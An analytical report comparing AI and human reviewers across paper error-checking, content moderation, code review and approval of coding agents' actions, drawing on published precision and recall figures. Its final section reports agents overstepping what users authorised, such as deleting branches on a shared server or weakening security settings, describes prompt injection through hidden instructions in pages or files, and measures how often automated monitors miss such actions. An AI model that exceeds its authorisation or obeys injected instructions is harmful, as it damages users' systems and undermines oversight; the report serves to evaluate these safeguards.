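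The risk grows when someone scans the literature in bulk. In *From Euler to Today*, Rivin (2025) ran an automated system on more than 37,000 mathematics papers, and it reported errors in seven works by Leonhard Euler. A checker with the flag rate and precision from *To Err Is Human* would raise about 172,000 flags on that many papers, about 29,000 of them false. Publishing the flags unchecked would leave thousands of authors having to defend correct work.

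In 2025 the biologist Carl Bergstrom objected to press coverage of an "unvetted and a total black box" error checker funded by its own cryptocurrency, whose holders would choose which papers to examine. Chris Leonard, who writes the newsletter Scalene (2025), replied that Bergstrom had a point but that many researchers don't have access to prompt, high-quality human review. Leonard works for a company that sells peer review services and was exploring AI assistance, so this isn't a neutral view, but it is a fair point that good human review often isn't the alternative to AI. It doesn't address the complaint that the tool was unvetted.

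The best answer to both objections is to treat each flag as a question until a person has checked it. PAT sent its reports only to the authors, who could ignore false alarms without harming their reputations. At the MLSys 2026 conference, authors fixed or clarified the problems an AI agent raised, and the agent then checked their responses. Both arrangements depend on authors wanting to find their own mistakes, so they would do little against fraud.

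## Content moderation decisions checked against written policy

In content moderation, the correct answer is set by a trained person's reading of a written policy, and trained people sometimes read the same rule differently. A violation therefore can't be confirmed the way a test confirms that a program fails or an author confirms that a proof is broken.

### How a platform reviews a post

Most large platforms work roughly like this:

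1. Policy staff write the rules, with definitions and exceptions.
2. An automated system checks each post and acts on the clearest violations. It may be a keyword filter, a classifier trained on past decisions, or a language model that reads the policy along with the post.
3. Human moderators decide uncertain cases and look at posts that users report.
4. Users who disagree with a decision can appeal to the platform and, in the EU, to an independent body.

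Moderation policies can be long and hard to apply. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (Majumdar, Paul and colleagues, 2026) reports about 3,000 words of policy at Bluesky, a small social network, and 26,000 at Meta. One of TikTok's rules on body exposure depends on whether an "inverted V" is visible. *Towards Autopilot Labeling for Short Video Content Governance* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the basic definition in 26 words and the expanded one in nearly 1,000. TikTok often updates its guidelines monthly, so an answer key based on them can go out of date quickly.

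Chen and colleagues at TikTok describe how the company labels videos to train its moderation models and measure how common violations are. For simple rules, such as the one against clickbait, one person labels each video and quality staff recheck a random sample. For sexually suggestive content, two people label each video separately and a third breaks ties. An AI that disagrees with the majority counts as wrong, even if its reading of the rule is defensible.

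### People and models on the same items

The clearest recent comparison comes from Zefr, a company that helps advertisers keep their ads away from unsuitable videos. *AI vs. Human Moderators* (Levi, Levi and colleagues, 2025) compared professional reviewers with six models on 1,500 videos in a dozen languages from TikTok, YouTube, Facebook and Instagram. The reviewers looked for drugs, alcohol and tobacco in one third of the videos; death, injury and military conflict in another third; and children's content in the rest. The fourth column below is calculated from the published precision and recall.

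| Reviewer | Recall | Precision | Acceptable videos flagged | Total cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Professional reviewers | 97% | 98% | about 2% | $974 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 98% | 84% | about 23% | $56 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite | 95% | 87% | about 17% | $28 |
| GPT-4o | 83% | 94% | about 7% | $419 |

Gemini 2.0 Flash matched the human reviewers on recall at about a seventeenth of the cost, but it flagged more than ten times as many acceptable videos, which leaves it well short of overtaking them. The human scores are probably too high, because the answer key was the reviewers' own labels, corrected only by a senior colleague who checked a sample. One correction involved a video about a fictional serial killer, which a reviewer had passed and every model had correctly flagged. The models are also old, and newer ones may raise fewer false alarms.

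The 2026 studies use newer models but don't score professional moderators on the same items. Majumdar and colleagues built ModerationBench from 4,000 Bluesky posts. Two of the researchers labelled each post using Bluesky's policy, and a third settled disagreements. In a random sample of 1,000 posts, 2.7% broke the rules. Bluesky's own moderation, which combines automated tools and staff, had flagged 12% of those, though it made no false removals. Google's Gemini 3.5 caught 67% with a precision of 55%, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 caught 58% with a precision of 31%.

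This comparison is with Bluesky's whole system, which may never have shown most of the missed posts to a person, so it doesn't show that Gemini beats a moderator who has the post in front of them. The researchers weren't expert moderators, and Bluesky doesn't publish the detailed rules its staff use, so some of the "missed" posts may have been acceptable under those rules. The number of violations was also small. If Gemini caught 18 of 27, its true recall could plausibly be between about 48% and 81%.

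At TikTok, the best combination of models found 75% of sexually suggestive videos, 79% of clickbait and 95% of poor-quality videos. Precision was lowest for clickbait, at 70%, even though about half the test videos broke the rule. Chen and colleagues give no human scores for these tests, but they report that adding the AI reduced human labelling work by 27% for sexually suggestive content, 52% for clickbait and 85% for inappropriate promotions, with no loss of quality compared with human labelling.

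TikTok accepts the AI's label for simple rules when the model is confident and otherwise brings in a person. If that person and the AI disagree, a second person decides. Chen and colleagues say that relying entirely on the AI is "not yet practical". They considered adding a second AI instead of a second person, but a second AI usually repeats the first one's label.

Sending only the uncertain cases to human moderators works best if the AI has low confidence when it is wrong. In a study of hate speech on TikTok, *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026) found that classifiers trained on labels from language models were more confident in their mistakes than classifiers trained on human labels, even when they made fewer mistakes overall. Fewer of those mistakes would therefore reach a moderator. TikTok partly guards against this by rechecking a sample of the labels it accepts automatically.

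### How 95% agreement can hide poor recall

Companies often describe an AI moderator by how often it agrees with experts. This can be very misleading when few posts break the rules. Suppose experts label 10,000 posts and find that 200 of them (2%) are violations.

| | Moderator A | Moderator B | Approves everything |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Violations caught, out of 200 | 50 | 180 | 0 |
| Acceptable posts removed, out of 9,800 | 350 | 480 | 0 |
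| Agreement with experts | 95% | 95% | 98% |
| Recall | 25% | 90% | 0% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.14 | 0.40 | 0 |

Moderators A and B each disagree with the experts on 500 posts, so their agreement scores are the same, but A misses 150 violations and B misses 20. A moderator that approved every post would have a higher agreement score than either, even though it would miss every violation.

*Cohen's kappa* corrects for the agreement two reviewers would reach by chance. It is the observed agreement minus the chance agreement, divided by one minus the chance agreement. Moderator A flags 4% of posts and the experts flag 2%, so they would agree by chance on 0.04 × 0.02 + 0.96 × 0.98, or 94.2% of posts. A's observed agreement of 95% is barely higher. Kappa is much more informative than raw agreement here, but it can't replace recall and the false-alarm rate because it combines missed violations and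 wrongful removals in one number.

In the Bluesky sample, the published precision and recall imply that Gemini 3.5 and Bluesky's own system each agreed with the researchers on about 97.6% of posts. A system that flagged nothing would have agreed on 97.3%. Gemini caught about 18 of the 27 violations while Bluesky's system caught about three, but Gemini's roughly 15 wrongful flags offset its extra catches in the agreement score.

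### When the moderators disagree

On Reddit, volunteers moderate each community with the help of bots. *The Gray Area* (Alipour, Phadke and colleagues, 2026) examines five years of logs from 24 communities, mostly political or controversial. About one in seven moderation actions belonged to a disputed case, in which one moderator approved an item and another removed it.

In most disputes, a person overrode a bot, usually by restoring something the bot had removed. For example, a filter for a banned topic removed a comment because "entrenched" contains "tren". The logs stop at the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, so these reversals mostly show the faults of crude filters, not of language models.

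Alipour and colleagues then gave six language models a balanced set of 24,000 cases, along with each community's rules. They scored each model by its F1, which combines precision and recall, averaged over approvals and removals. The best model, Llama 70B, scored 0.61 on cases that human moderators hadn't disputed and 0.59 on cases where a bot was involved in the dispute. When only people had disagreed, it scored about 0.51, close to the 0.50 or so expected from random guessing. The models saw each comment without the surrounding conversation, which may explain why even the undisputed cases were hard. Language models may therefore be more useful for correcting a keyword filter's mistakes than for settling disagreements between moderators.

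ModerationBench has a similar split between easy and hard cases. The researchers' kappa was 0.81 across the whole benchmark. It fell to 0.27 when two of them judged which of two AI models had made the better decision on posts the models had labelled differently. When one model called a post rude and the other called it safe, the two researchers agreed on the better decision only 40% of the time.

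Recall on posts like these depends partly on whose labels are used as the answer key. A fair test would therefore also report how the experts score against each other, as Kim and colleagues did for referees of scientific papers.

Another option is to give more weight to experienced moderators. In the Reddit disputes between human moderators, the one who reversed a decision had served an average of 51 days longer than the one who made it. But that may reflect authority within the team as much as better judgement.

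### Transparency reports and appeals

The EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms to publish data on their moderation. According to the European Commission, this includes the accuracy and error rate of automated systems. The first reports in a common format were due in late February 2026. Creatives Unite's *Tech Giants File Transparency Reports Under New DSA Rules* says the reports must also give the share of decisions made with automation and the number of complaints that led to a reversal.

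TikTok reported 112 million removals in the EU for the second half of 2025. Mobile Marketing Reads' *TikTok EU users reach 178 million* reports that 93.8% were automated and that 97.6% of the automated decisions were later confirmed as accurate. If those rates apply to all 112 million, automated systems made about 2.5 million wrongful removals in six months. The 97.6% measures precision, so it doesn't show how many violations TikTok missed. Measuring recall would require people to check a sample of the posts that stayed up.

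Appeals have the same gap. Someone whose post is removed usually finds out and has a reason to object, but when a platform wrongly leaves a post up, its author has no reason to complain and nobody else may know that it breaks a rule. Appeals Centre Europe handles disputes with six platforms, including Facebook, TikTok and YouTube, and its *Transparency Report* (2026) says that it accepts cases about content left up. But somebody still has to see the post, recognise the violation and bring a dispute.

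eucrim's *Two Years of the Digital Services Act* reports that independent dispute bodies reviewed more than 1,800 cases and overturned the platform in 52% of those resolved. This doesn't mean that platforms get half their decisions wrong, because people mostly dispute decisions they think are mistaken. A falling number of appeals is also hard to interpret. The decisions may have improved, or appealing may have become harder.

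### Random samples of what users see

Checking a random sample of posts is the best way to find violations that nobody reported. In *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation*, Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues (2026) randomly sampled 540,000 tweets in eight languages from one day in September 2022 and had three trained native speakers label each one. About 0.29% were hateful under the policy of Twitter (now X) at the time, enough for a typical user to see one roughly every two days.

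Five months later, 80% of the hateful tweets were still online, and violent ones were no more likely to have disappeared than the rest. The 20% that had disappeared overstates Twitter's recall, because some users delete their own tweets and hateful tweets disappeared only slightly more often than others. Counting successful appeals could not have revealed a failure on this scale.

The same sample shows that fully automating the job would be hard. GPT-5.1 achieved high recall only with very low precision. The other systems often confused hate with language that was merely offensive, or with tweets that quoted hate to discuss it. But they were useful for choosing which tweets people should read. About half of the hateful tweets were in the top 3.2% of the systems' scores, and roughly one in every 22 tweets in that group was hateful. Tonneau and colleagues conclude that the main limit is how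 many people platforms employ, not the technology.

Platforms can run audits like this themselves. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) describes a Pinterest system that estimates each day how common violations are. A model helps choose the sample so that it contains enough rare violations, and the calculation then corrects for their higher chance of selection. A language model labels the sample, and Pinterest tests that model against a "gold set" of trusted labels. The gold set is essential because if the labeling model misses the same violations as the model that moderates the site, the audit won't detect them.

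### What happened when platforms cut moderators

In *Boosting Your Support and Safety on Meta's Apps With AI*, Meta (2026) announced in March that it would rely less on outside moderation companies. It said that in early tests, new AI systems had caught twice as much adult sexual solicitation as its review teams, with over 60% fewer mistakes. People would still make the highest-risk decisions, such as those on appeals against disabled accounts.

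*Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI* (Hutchinson, 2026) reported that AI was doing half of Meta's content review by June. *Why Meta plans to replace 90% of content moderation with AI* (The News International, 2026) cites a *Financial Times* report that Meta wanted AI to do more than 90% by the end of the year. That target was for the review workload in certain formats, not for staff, as Hutchinson's headline suggests.

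In November, Meta employees told the *Guardian* that the change had been "a mess", according to *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Harrison Dupré, 2026). They said the AI often removed acceptable posts and struggled with nuance, especially outside English. Some teams had only half or two thirds of their former staff, and users found it harder to get mistakes corrected.

Meta denied that its moderation was broken and said that in its latest tests the AI made 13% fewer mistakes than people and found 10% more violations. If accurate, those results would put the AI ahead of human reviewers, but by far less than the March figures suggested. If moderators had caught 50 of every 100 violations, the AI would have caught 55.

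Meta doesn't say in its statement which languages or rules the tests covered, how much time the people had, or who wrote the answer key. The employees' account is weak evidence too, because wrongful removals also happened when people did more of the moderation, and nobody outside the company has compared error rates before and after that changed. An independent check of a random sample of decisions could settle the matter.

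TikTok is also cutting moderators in favour of AI, and dismissed workers are contesting the cuts (Elton, 2026, *TikTok is cutting human moderators in favour of AI*). Elton's report came out in November, a month after TikTok researchers wrote that they couldn't yet rely entirely on AI for labelling. Labelling and moderation are different jobs, but both apply the same rules to the same kinds of video.

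### Smaller languages, coded speech and satire

AI moderators do worse in some languages than in others. In a test for sexually suggestive content, TikTok's AI wrongly flagged 13.2% of acceptable videos in the weakest of its five largest language groups, compared with 8.6% overall. Chen and colleagues don't give figures for smaller languages. In the Twitter study, the AI systems did particularly badly in non-European languages. Every model in Levi and colleagues' test misclassified a Japanese video about caffeine addiction as one about drugs, alcohol or tobacco.

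Human moderation is also uneven across languages. Tonneau and colleagues simulated what Twitter's moderators could achieve if AI ranked the tweets they reviewed. With the staff numbers Twitter reported, English, French and German users would see meaningfully less hate, while Arabic, Spanish and Portuguese would remain "effectively unmoderated". Even a mediocre AI could improve moderation in a language with almost no moderators. Meta says its new systems work in languages spoken by 98% of people online, up from about 80 languages, but these figures don't measure accuracy. APC's *Meta's AI ambitions and platform integrity in South Asia* warns that Meta's cuts to its safety teams could endanger people in countries where its past failures have led to violence.

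Some posts use forbidden words for an acceptable purpose. *Policy Over Purpose* (2026) tested whether models can distinguish members of a group reclaiming a slur from someone using it as an insult. Llama Guard 3, a Meta model for detecting unsafe content, put both uses in largely the same categories. WildGuard, another specialised model, was right only 37% of the time.

Specialised safety models also did badly on Bluesky posts. Llama Guard 4 had an F1 of 0.14 using its own rules and 0.24 using Bluesky's, while the general model it was built from scored 0.44. A platform that wants to apply its own policy may therefore do better with a general model.

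Satire is difficult for a similar reason, since a parody of a bigot may use the same words as a real bigot. None of these comparisons gives a separate score for satire, so the results for quoted hate and reclaimed slurs are the closest available evidence.

Coded speech looks harmless, and its meaning can change quickly. *It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT* (2026) argues that AI "can only look backward" and that communities need people to deliberate, hear appeals and interpret their values. The first claim is too strong if it means AI can't apply a new rule, because a platform can add one to the model's instructions the same day. But somebody first has to notice that a code word has a new meaning. Meta says its AI can adapt to new slang, code words and emoji meanings, but it hasn't said how often the AI catches them before a person does.

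## Results from teams that use AI code review

Many software teams now have an AI reviewer read each change before a person approves it. A typical review goes like this:

1. The AI reads the change and searches the rest of the code base for anything the change could affect.
2. If it suspects a bug, it runs the code to find out whether the bug is real.
3. It rechecks its findings, drops the doubtful ones and ranks the rest by severity.
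4. It comments on the lines concerned. The author then fixes the problem, replies or ignores the comment.

Many earlier tools were given little more than the changed lines. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2025) reports that OpenAI's GPT-5 caught more critical issues and raised fewer false alarms when it could read the whole repository and run code.

A team can judge its AI reviewer by the comments it makes, the comments developers accept, or the failures it misses. The table ranks these measures from weakest to strongest.

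| Measure | What it shows | How it can improve without better review |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Comments made | How active the reviewer is | The reviewer raises more trivial or false points |
| Comments accepted | How often developers think a comment is worth acting on | The reviewer sticks to easy points, or developers accept comments without checking them |
| Failures escaped | How many failures got past review | The code gets cleaner, the risky changes go elsewhere, or nobody has found the failures yet |

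### OpenAI's rule for when to comment

OpenAI designed its reviewer, which is part of its coding tool Codex, to comment only when the expected benefit outweighs the cost. Trębacz and colleagues write the value of a comment as:

chance it is right × cost it saves − cost of checking it − chance it is wrong × cost of a false alarm

Suppose a comment takes 10 minutes to check, and a false alarm does another 20 minutes' worth of harm through distraction and lost trust. If the bug would take five hours to fix later, the comment is worth making when it has at least a 9% chance of being right. If the bug would take half an hour, the threshold rises to 60%. A comment about a typo that would waste five minutes of someone's time isn't worth making even if it is certainly right.

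OpenAI accepted slightly lower recall for higher precision because developers stop using a reviewer that is slow or noisy. Teams can adjust this tradeoff, from reporting only the most certain and critical bugs to reporting as many findings as possible. OpenAI tolerates more false alarms in the automated checks it uses to train code-writing models, so that they catch more mistakes. The reviewer that developers see therefore has lower recall than the model could reach, and a comparison with human reviewers should state which setting it used.

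Pull request authors at OpenAI changed their code after 52.7% of the AI reviewer's comments. The rate was 53% on pull requests from people and 46% on those Codex wrote by itself. The remaining comments weren't all false alarms, since an author can agree with a comment and still decide the fix isn't worth the time. The reviewer made no comment on 64% of the pull requests Codex wrote, and these rates don't measure how many of those contained bugs.

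Trębacz and colleagues measured recall using issues that an earlier AI reviewer had raised and people had confirmed. They tested how many of those issues GPT-5.1-Codex found with different amounts of compute. It found a large share of the serious issues even when it used a small fraction of the compute needed to write the code. Its recall was consistently higher on human-written code than on code written by Codex, and reducing compute lowered recall more on the Codex code.

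Trębacz and colleagues acknowledge that this answer key gives no credit for correct new findings. It may also favour the newer model, which probably flags many of the same issues as its predecessor.

They also report that fewer merged pull requests now need follow-up bug fixes. This would be the best evidence in their account because it concerns failures that review missed, but they give no figures. They warn that teams could come to treat a clean review as a guarantee of safety.

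### More comments and few objections at Anthropic

Anthropic's Code Review, which launched in March 2026, runs several AI agents in parallel to look for bugs and then verifies what they find. A review takes about 20 minutes and costs $15 to $25 on average. A person still has to approve the change.

Before Anthropic used an AI code review tool, 16% of its pull requests received substantive review comments, and now 54% do. The tool flagged a routine-looking one-line change that would have broken a service's login checks, and the engineer said afterwards that they wouldn't have caught it. But the increase doesn't show how many of the extra comments were about failures or how many failures the tool missed.

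The tool finds an average of 7.5 issues in changes of over 1,000 lines and 0.5 in changes of under 50 lines, so it finds fewer issues per line in the large changes. Large changes may contain more simple code, or the tool may miss more issues in them. The number of comments isn't enough to tell which.

Engineers marked less than 1% of findings as incorrect, but this is weaker evidence of precision than it looks, because a developer who thinks a comment is wrong can ignore it without marking it. The rate can depend heavily on whether unrated comments are counted. Visitors to OpenAIReview, the paper-checking tool, voted down about 1% of all its comments but 41% of those they voted on.

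Anthropic's engineers probably respond to more comments than those visitors did, and the visitors who voted may have been unusually annoyed. A rate below 1% suggests that the tool rarely makes obvious mistakes, since engineers who saw many would presumably complain. To show that 99% of findings are correct, someone would have to check a random sample of all findings, including those that nobody answered.

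### Why developers adopt fewer AI suggestions

A much larger study of open-source projects makes AI reviewers look worse. Zhong, Noei and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review*, collected 278,790 review conversations from 300 projects on GitHub. They looked for suggestions that included replacement code and counted one as adopted if three conditions held:

- A later commit changed the same line and brought it closer to the suggested code than to the original.
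- Nobody undid the change before the merge.
- The project merged the pull request.

| Reviewer | Suggestions | Adopted | Approximate number adopted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Human | 25,673 | 56.5% | 14,500 |
| AI | 88,011 | 16.6% | 14,600 |

Developers adopted about as many suggestions from the AI reviewers as from the human reviewers, but the AI reviewers made more than three times as many. By OpenAI's rule, many of the AI reviewers' comments probably weren't worth making.

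Developers adopted 53.7% of human reviewers' suggestions about defects and 16.7% of those from AI. The human figure is based on only 616 suggestions, compared with 33,019 from AI. Human reviewers often describe a problem without writing the replacement code, so the low count doesn't mean they found few defects. The gap was smaller when Zhong and colleagues counted any related code change. On human-written code, human comments led directly to a change in 47.6% of conversations, compared with 24.5% for AI comments.

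Adoption partly measures correctness. Zhong and colleagues examined 383 AI suggestions that developers had answered but not adopted. The suggested code was wrong in 28.7% of cases. In another 24.0%, the developer fixed the problem a different way, and in 11.2% the developer claimed to have fixed it but the researchers found no matching commit. So in about a third of these cases, the AI seems to have pointed to a real problem even though its suggestion counts as not adopted. This is one reason the 16.6% adoption rate isn't comparable to OpenAI's 52.7%, which counts any code change that addresses the comment.

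Relevance also affects whether developers adopt a suggestion. Developers considered 16.4% of the unadopted suggestions unnecessary and rejected another 10.2% because they preferred a different approach or style. *From Code Review to Code Critique* (2026) reports a similar pattern at Meta, where security made up 2.0% of the AI reviewer's comments but 20.1% of the AI comments that developers acted on. Best practices and standards made up 30.8% of the comments but only 3.5% of those that developers acted on. The two sets of comments may not match exactly, but developers apparently cared much more about the security comments. An AI reviewer could therefore raise its acceptance rate a lot by choosing its topics better, even if it found no more bugs.

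Developers may adopt human suggestions more often than AI suggestions partly for social reasons. A human reviewer often decides whether to merge the change, so a developer who ignores that person's advice risks having the change rejected. A developer can ignore a bot without offending anyone, and more than 85% of the conversations that an AI started ended after its first comment. A trial that hid who wrote each comment could show how much of the gap comes from the reviewer's authority.

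The tools in the study are also fairly old. Zhong and colleagues included a tool only after it could plan a review and interact with the development environment, which GitHub Copilot could do from May 2025. Their data end in November 2025 and don't identify the version of each tool. Some comments from human accounts may also be partly AI-written. The study is good evidence that AI reviewers in 2025 made many suggestions that developers didn't want, but it provides little evidence about the reviewers teams use now.

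### What happened after the merge

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* studied 802 developers whose company ordered them to double their output. The share of pull requests with any human review fell from 89% to 68%, while the share with an AI review rose from about 19% to 84%. The share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from 39% to 21%.

The share of pull requests that were reverts declined slightly, according to *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*. It should have risen if human reviewers had been catching many serious bugs that the AI missed. In the two weeks after an AI-written change was merged, its author was also no more likely to open a bug fix in the same repository than to add a feature there.

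This is mildly reassuring, but AI was writing about 90% of the pull requests by the end of the study, so a change in code quality could have hidden a change in review quality, in either direction. Rapid growth in the number of changes also lowers the share of reverts for a while, because many of the new changes have problems nobody has found yet.

The study estimates that AI use at its April 2026 level raised the number of bug fixes per developer to 2.6 times its earlier level, compared with 1.8 times for all pull requests. Developers may have been using AI to clear old bugs or fixing new ones that had escaped review. The study had no issue-tracker data to show which.

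Revert counts also leave out problems that nobody considers urgent. *Characterizing the Quality Profile of AI-Generated C++ in Production* (2026) found that developers reverted AI-written code less often than human-written code. But by early 2026, the AI-written code's use of computing resources had grown to about 1.31 times its baseline, compared with 1.25 times for human-written code. A reviewer might well want to catch wasteful code, but few people would revert a working change for that reason.

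### Less human attention per line

Newman, Bird and colleagues surveyed 2,590 developers at a large software company in July and August 2026 for *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026). Most of the researchers work at Microsoft. Of the developers who answered the question about quality, 78% said AI had made their reviews better and 4% said worse. On speed, 68% said AI had made them faster and 11% said slower.

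These are impressions, and they conflict with a controlled study mentioned earlier, in which AI-written reviews didn't save expert developers time or help them find more serious problems. Only 9% of survey recipients responded, so enthusiasts may be overrepresented.

In the same survey, developers who used AI for review reported slightly more difficulty keeping up with pull requests than those who didn't, probably because the busiest reviewers had the most reason to try it. 47% said that since AI-assisted coding began, they more often review less thoroughly than they want to, while 19% said this happens less often. 40% said they see subtly incorrect code more often, and 26% said they see it less. One developer described an AI-written fix that solved its intended problem but broke how people viewed their mail "like 99% of the time". The team noticed only after the change had gone in.

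A smaller survey, *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), found that 140 of 202 developers (69%) agreed that line-by-line review can't keep up with code from AI agents. About half said it was hard to spot problems in code that looks plausible.

In the open-source AI projects where human comments per line have roughly halved, the drop was larger for code written with AI. By June 2026, pull requests with traceable AI use got 36% as many human comments per thousand lines as pull requests had in early 2024, and other pull requests got 46% as many, according to *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*. The most extreme group was 42 accounts that used automation to submit at least 300 merged pull requests in a quarter. The share of their pull requests that got a human review fell from about 50% in early 2024 to below 30%.

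Human reviewers seem to be giving roughly the same attention to much more code, so they may not be putting in less effort overall. The median regular contributor submitted 183% more code than in early 2024, or 2.8 times as much. With 46% as many comments per line, that would mean about 30% more comments in total. This estimate is rough because it combines a median with an average across all projects. But it is consistent with the results from the company with 802 developers, where the typical reviewer kept writing comments in about three reviews a month while the number of pull requests tripled.

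### Rollouts that measured escaped failures

Meta has published the closest thing to a test of whether AI review lets more failures through than human review. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) describes RADAR, a system that merges some changes without waiting for a human reviewer. A change normally has to meet eligibility rules, get a low score from a model that predicts production incidents, and pass an AI review and automated checks. The AI reviewer must have a confidence of at least 8 out of 10 and find only safe kinds of change, such as removing unused code or adding tests.

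RADAR reviewed 535,290 changes and merged 331,720 of them. The merged changes were reverted at a third of the rate of other changes and caused production incidents at a fiftieth of the rate. In a footnote, Adams and colleagues seem to say that experts examined the incidents and judged that a human reviewer would have caught none of them.

These results are impressive for a system that handles up to 25,000 changes a day, but they don't show that AI reviews better than people do. RADAR picks the safest changes, which should cause fewer incidents whoever reviews them. For example, Adams and colleagues describe a risk score that flags 10% of changes, including 60% of those that cause incidents. Even without AI review, the other 90% would then cause incidents at about 7% of the rate of the flagged changes. Some automated edits also skip the AI review because people have already approved the rule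 that generates them.

Meta later relaxed the limit on the risk score, from the safest 25% of changes to the safest 50%. Adams and colleagues give the same overall incident and revert rates for both stages, so their figures can't be used to compare failures before and after. They leave the rate of escaped defects to future work.

Another Meta rollout had a less favourable result. In spring 2026, teams could opt in to a process in which authors checked their own changes with help from AI, and some changes were merged before a colleague had reviewed them. *From Code Review to Code Critique* reports that Meta attributed no defects to these changes, but developers reverted 0.33% of them, compared with 0.17% of ordinary changes. Only 78 authors a week were completing the process by late spring, so the difference may come from only a few reverts.

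In a separate test, the AI tool that points these authors to risky code found only 9.7% of the issues that human reviewers had raised. That may understate the tool's ability, because humans wrote the answer key. Still, if these changes really were as safe as ordinary ones, that was probably more because Meta chose suitable changes and tested them well than because the AI matched human reviewers.

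Trials that assign changes to different groups avoid this selection problem, but the published ones measured review speed. *DeputyDev* (2025) describes a test in which TATA 1mg, an Indian online pharmacy, divided about 720 pull requests among an AI-reviewed group and two control groups. The median review took about 25 minutes with AI and 46 without. In *AI-Assisted Fixes to Code Review Comments at Scale* (2025), Meta ran randomised trials of AI-written fixes and monitored how long reviews took. Neither compared how many bugs escaped review.

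A better trial would randomly assign low-risk changes to AI review alone or to AI review plus a human, then count reverts, incidents and later bug fixes in both groups. Because failures are rare, the trial would have to be large. If 0.17% of changes normally end in a revert, each group would need roughly 130,000 changes to have a good chance of detecting a drop of a quarter. The company with 802 developers produced fewer than 200,000 pull requests in 28 months, too few for such a trial. Meta could assign enough changes within weeks, but would then have to wait for the failures to surface.

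## AI review of agents' actions and research proposals

A code reviewer who suspects a bug can run the code to check. Someone approving an AI agent's next action can't always test it first, because running a dangerous command would do the damage the review is meant to prevent. Someone judging a research proposal may have to wait months for the results.

### Approving an agent's next action

Coding agents such as OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code run commands on a computer, and occasionally one does more than the user wanted. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a user who asked an agent to "clean up old branches" (separate lines of work on the same code). The agent issued a command to delete branches on the shared server, although the user may have meant only the local ones.

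In Codex, the usual safeguard works like this:

1. The agent acts freely inside a *sandbox*, a restricted part of the computer.
2. If it wants to do something outside the sandbox, such as connect to the internet, it has to ask.
3. A person reads the request and approves or refuses it.

OpenAI's Auto-review, released in April 2026, gives step 3 to a second AI agent, which weighs what the user asked for against the harm the action could do. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with 10,000 actions, of which 720 needed approval. Auto-review approved 713 and refused seven. The first agent found a safer way to continue after four of the refusals and stopped to ask the user after the other three. Codex stops for human approval about 200 times less often with Auto-review than without it.

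Auto-review approved 99.1% of a sample of requests that OpenAI's staff had approved. It refused 90.3% of synthetic cases of overeager action, such as an agent weakening security settings without permission. It refused 99.3% of synthetic cases of the main kinds of *prompt injection*, in which someone hides instructions in a web page or file to take over the agent.

These tests show that Auto-review was good enough for OpenAI to adopt, but not that it catches more than people do, because nobody gave the synthetic cases to people. The 99.1% figure is also based on the assumption that every human approval was correct. If a careless user approved something dangerous and Auto-review refused it, the refusal counts against Auto-review.

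Auto-review did less well in a test that OpenAI didn't design. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that Trajectory Labs, an outside evaluator, made 720 prompt injection attempts against Codex. The attempts succeeded 19.0% of the time without a reviewer and 5.8% with Auto-review, a reduction of about 70%. Anthropic, a competitor, commissioned the test, and OpenAI has since updated Auto-review. Still, 70% is well below the 99.3% recall on OpenAI's own synthetic cases, so recall on a company's own cases may not carry over to someone else's.

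### What people approve

Anthropic's auto mode does a similar job in Claude Code. Its developers wanted to replace a human check that seemed to have become a habit, since Anthropic had earlier reported that users approved 93% of permission prompts, and the rate was 97% by August 2026.

To find out whether people are paying attention, someone has to show them a command they should refuse. A high approval rate doesn't prove that they are careless, because auto-review also approves about 99% of requests and nobody takes that as evidence that it fails to check them.

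Anthropic did this with 1,053 paid professional testers, who thought they were taking part in a general coding study. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one ordinary permission prompt. (Approving it did no harm.) Auto mode then judged the same commands. The numbers of commands in each group follow from the published totals:

| | Auto mode blocked it | Auto mode allowed it |
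| --- | --- | --- |
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

The testers caught 13.6% of the dangerous commands and auto mode caught 89%. If both had reviewed every command and either could block it, they would have caught 89.6%, so adding these testers to auto mode would have helped very little. This is rare direct evidence on whether AI alone does as well as AI plus a human.

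But the human baseline was low. The testers worked in a study environment where they had nothing of their own to lose, and nobody had asked them to look out for dangerous commands. People in the *Less is More* experiment caught far more flaws when told to look for security problems. Testers also caught fewer dangerous commands as they tired, from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, so people who saw far fewer prompts might do better.

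The experiment also didn't compare false alarms. In an earlier test on 10,000 real actions, Anthropic found that auto mode blocked 0.4% of the harmless ones, so it probably didn't beat the testers by refusing nearly everything. Together, the two tests are good evidence that auto mode has overtaken people who click through prompts.

They are much weaker evidence about people who read every command. The earlier tests included 52 real overeager actions, and auto mode missed 17% of them, or about nine. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, auto mode had recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had authorised the action. Anthropic says that for someone who carefully approves each action by hand, switching to auto mode is "arguably a regression". Nobody measured how many of the 52 actions careful people would have caught. In some cases an employee had refused the action,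 so the human reviewer had succeeded by definition.

Anthropic could have chosen higher recall. Auto mode first applies a quick filter, which missed only 6.6% of the overeager actions but blocked 8.5% of harmless ones. A slower second check of the flagged actions cut false alarms to 0.4% but let more dangerous actions through. Like the designers of OpenAI's code reviewer, Anthropic accepted missing some failures to avoid annoying users. Many of those users would otherwise have no review at all, since a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission checks switched off.

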